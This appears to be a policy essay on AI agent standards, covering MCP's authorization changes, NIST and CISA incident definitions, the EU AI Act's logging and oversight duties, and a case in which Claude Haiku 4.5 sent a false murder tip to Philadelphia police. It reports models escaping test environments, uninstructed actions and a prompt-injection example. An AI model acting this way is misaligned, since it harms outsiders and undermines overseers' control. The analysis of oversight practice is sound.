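The first version of MCP was mainly for connecting a model to programs on the user's own computer, where the lack of authorization mattered less. Developers who put MCP servers on the Internet had to devise their own access controls until the March 2025 revision added authorization, which was still optional. A careless developer could follow the specification and still leave a server open to anyone, much as a domain owner can publish a DMARC record that requests no action.

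The June revision required software connecting to a server to state which server it wanted an access token for. Without that requirement, a malicious server might receive a token that also worked somewhere else.

Sessions caused a separate problem by making it harder to spread load across copies of a server. Under the March 2025 rules, a server could give a client an identifier to include in every later request. If a company runs twenty copies of its server and only one stores a client's session, the company must either send all of that client's requests to that copy or have the copies share session data. Without sessions in the protocol, any copy can answer any request, and an application that needs to keep data between requests can store it elsewhere.

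The change came in the same month that the IETF considered writing a session protocol. In Vienna, Maxwell Gerber asked how a new session layer would work with MCP, which was dropping its own. Jonathan Rosenberg instead thought MCP's difficulties showed the need for a separate protocol, which could provide sessions and still let companies add servers freely. Both views are plausible, because a simple tool call needs little memory while a long conversation by voice and video may need a lot. But if the IETF had copied MCP's sessions into a standard in 2025, it would probably have had to revise it within about a year.

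MCP could make these reversals because it was young and its software was easy to update. It supported batches for only three months. Developers still had to keep up with the changes, which would be hard for a hospital or bank that certifies its software once a year. Moving MCP to the Linux Foundation gave other companies a formal role in governing it but didn't make its versions more stable.

### US advice on agents and incidents

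The US government has so far left technical standards for agents to industry. On 17 February 2026, NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the initiative was a response to fears that people would be slow to adopt agents they didn't trust or couldn't connect. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity and authorization by 2 April. Unlike GOSIP, the initiative didn't tell agencies which protocols to buy.

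The government's advice became more specific after that summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. In October three agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the government's most detailed advice on securing test environments.

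The practices refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, now the government's preferred term. The official definition of an SI agent is much broader than the usual philosophical meaning of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's. It covers any system that can take in information, interact with its surroundings and act by itself towards a goal. Such a system usually consists of a generative model and the software that gives it tools. The travel agent would qualify, although the advice is mainly for organisations that train or test much more capable systems. NIST's centre for this work has changed its name to match, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

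NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. The travel agent's 900-euro limit shows how the definitions work:

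| Event | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The agent pays 930 euros without asking | Control incident, if the action is significant |
| The agent tries to pay 930 euros, and the software blocks it | Near-miss, if an incident was a real risk |
| Hidden text on a hotel's website tricks the agent into paying 930 euros | Not a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| The traveller raises the limit, and the agent pays 930 euros | Neither |

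The first, third and fourth events would look the same on the traveller's bank statement. An investigator would need a record of what the agent had read and what the traveller had told it to tell them apart. The definitions therefore depend on audit records whose format nobody has settled.

The definitions also depend on the word "significant". The agencies tell each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave shared incident severity scores to future work. One laboratory might report a wrongly sent email as an incident while another files it as a minor fault, so comparing their totals would mean little. Publishing the definitions first was still reasonable, because a good scale needs examples of what goes wrong and companies can start collecting those now. But companies may build their procedures around private scales and later resist a common one.

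*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists collecting, keeping and analysing evidence as its fifth practice and notifying the government as its ninth. Other practices would help produce that evidence. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA advise sending any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which could give an auditor a record from outside the agent's own software.

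Most of the advice leaves companies free to choose their methods, and the agencies expect the details to keep changing as new technical solutions appear. They are firmer about human oversight. Johnson reports that they want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that they warn companies not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that companies relied almost entirely on AI monitors because there was too much data for researchers to read. People will have to choose which alerts to examine, as they do with requests from agents.

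NIST held a workshop in May with more than 400 participants and published a report on it in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, together with other unintended actions that its models took on real websites during tests and internal use. The website had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic said these actions had minimal impact overall. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

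The harm could have been greater. If a detective had believed the tip, an innocent person might have come under suspicion, and for two months nobody would have told the detective that a model had made it up.

A duty to report quickly would have solved only part of the problem, because a company can't report an action it hasn't noticed. Better monitoring might have caught the tip on the day the model sent it. The police couldn't easily have reported the incident, since a false tip from a model can look much like one from a person. With an identifier showing which company was running the agent, they would have known whom to ask. The October practices recommend a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, but outsiders will use it only if they know an AI agent was involved.

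The case also tests the new definitions. The agencies say a control incident could involve unauthorised communication with outside parties. If nobody had instructed the model to send the tip, sending it might count as an incident, or it might not, because the website filtered the tip out and nothing followed. Without a shared severity score, the company would have to decide whether its own model's action was significant. A simple rule could require companies to tell any outsider an agent has contacted without permission, regardless of how serious the company thinks the contact was, so that the police could judge the importance of a tip about a murder for themselves.

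### Europe's law and its missing standards

The European Union legislated first and left the technical details for later. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. An agent that ranks job applicants would be in this group, but one that books holidays normally would not.

| Duty | What the law requires | What standards still have to settle |
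|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The system can automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | Which events and fields to record, and how to protect them |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can understand the system, override its output and stop it | How to show that people can do this in practice |

Both duties are closer to outcome standards than to mechanism standards. Article 12 names no file format or signature algorithm, and for high-risk systems in general, legislators left engineers to decide what counts as a relevant event. The article is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Legislators could list these fields because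 they had a particular use in mind.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system should also remain aware that they may trust it too much. This is sensible, but awareness alone won't prevent careless approvals. A useful standard would require tests of whether overseers catch planted mistakes, as well as a stop button.

In May 2023, before the law was final, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the supporting standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers only logging. Neither was finished when the Commission proposed a delay that November.

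Companies don't have to use these standards. But once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the duties it covers. Without that presumption, the company has to show in some other way that its logs and oversight are good enough, and two inspectors might disagree about whether they are.

The duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those built into products such as medical devices. The EU has moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had suggested starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for and give companies on the standards committees less reason to work slowly, but the duties could start before the standards are ready.

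The law generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Like the American electrical code, it spares owners the expense of rebuilding what they have. But because of the postponement, a recruitment system that a company launches in 2027 may escape duties it would have faced under the original timetable, and could stay in use for years.

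### Freezing methods or retrofitting assurance

TechNet, an American trade association for technology companies, has warned that premature mandates could freeze security methods. WEP is good evidence for this worry, and a law requiring a particular signature algorithm for agents' logs could do similar damage. Although the warning may be right, TechNet's members also have a financial reason to call a mandate premature, because they would have to pay for any new duties.

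The warning applies much less to a duty to keep evidence or report an incident. A company that replaces its entire security system can still tell the police that its agent sent them a false tip. In Europe, the danger comes more from the supporting standards than from Articles 12 and 14. If a harmonised standard specifies only one way to protect logs, many companies will adopt it for the legal protection, even though the law lets them choose another.

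A January 2026 paper on interoperability takes the opposite position, that assurance cannot be retrofitted. This is too strong as a general rule, because engineers retrofitted both email authentication and post-quantum encryption. But the email retrofit was slow and broke mailing lists, so "difficult to retrofit" would be more accurate.

The paper's claim is almost literally correct for records, because no later standard can recover what earlier logs left out. Other companies' logs might fill some of the gaps, if those logs still exist. Under the AI Act, companies generally have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months.
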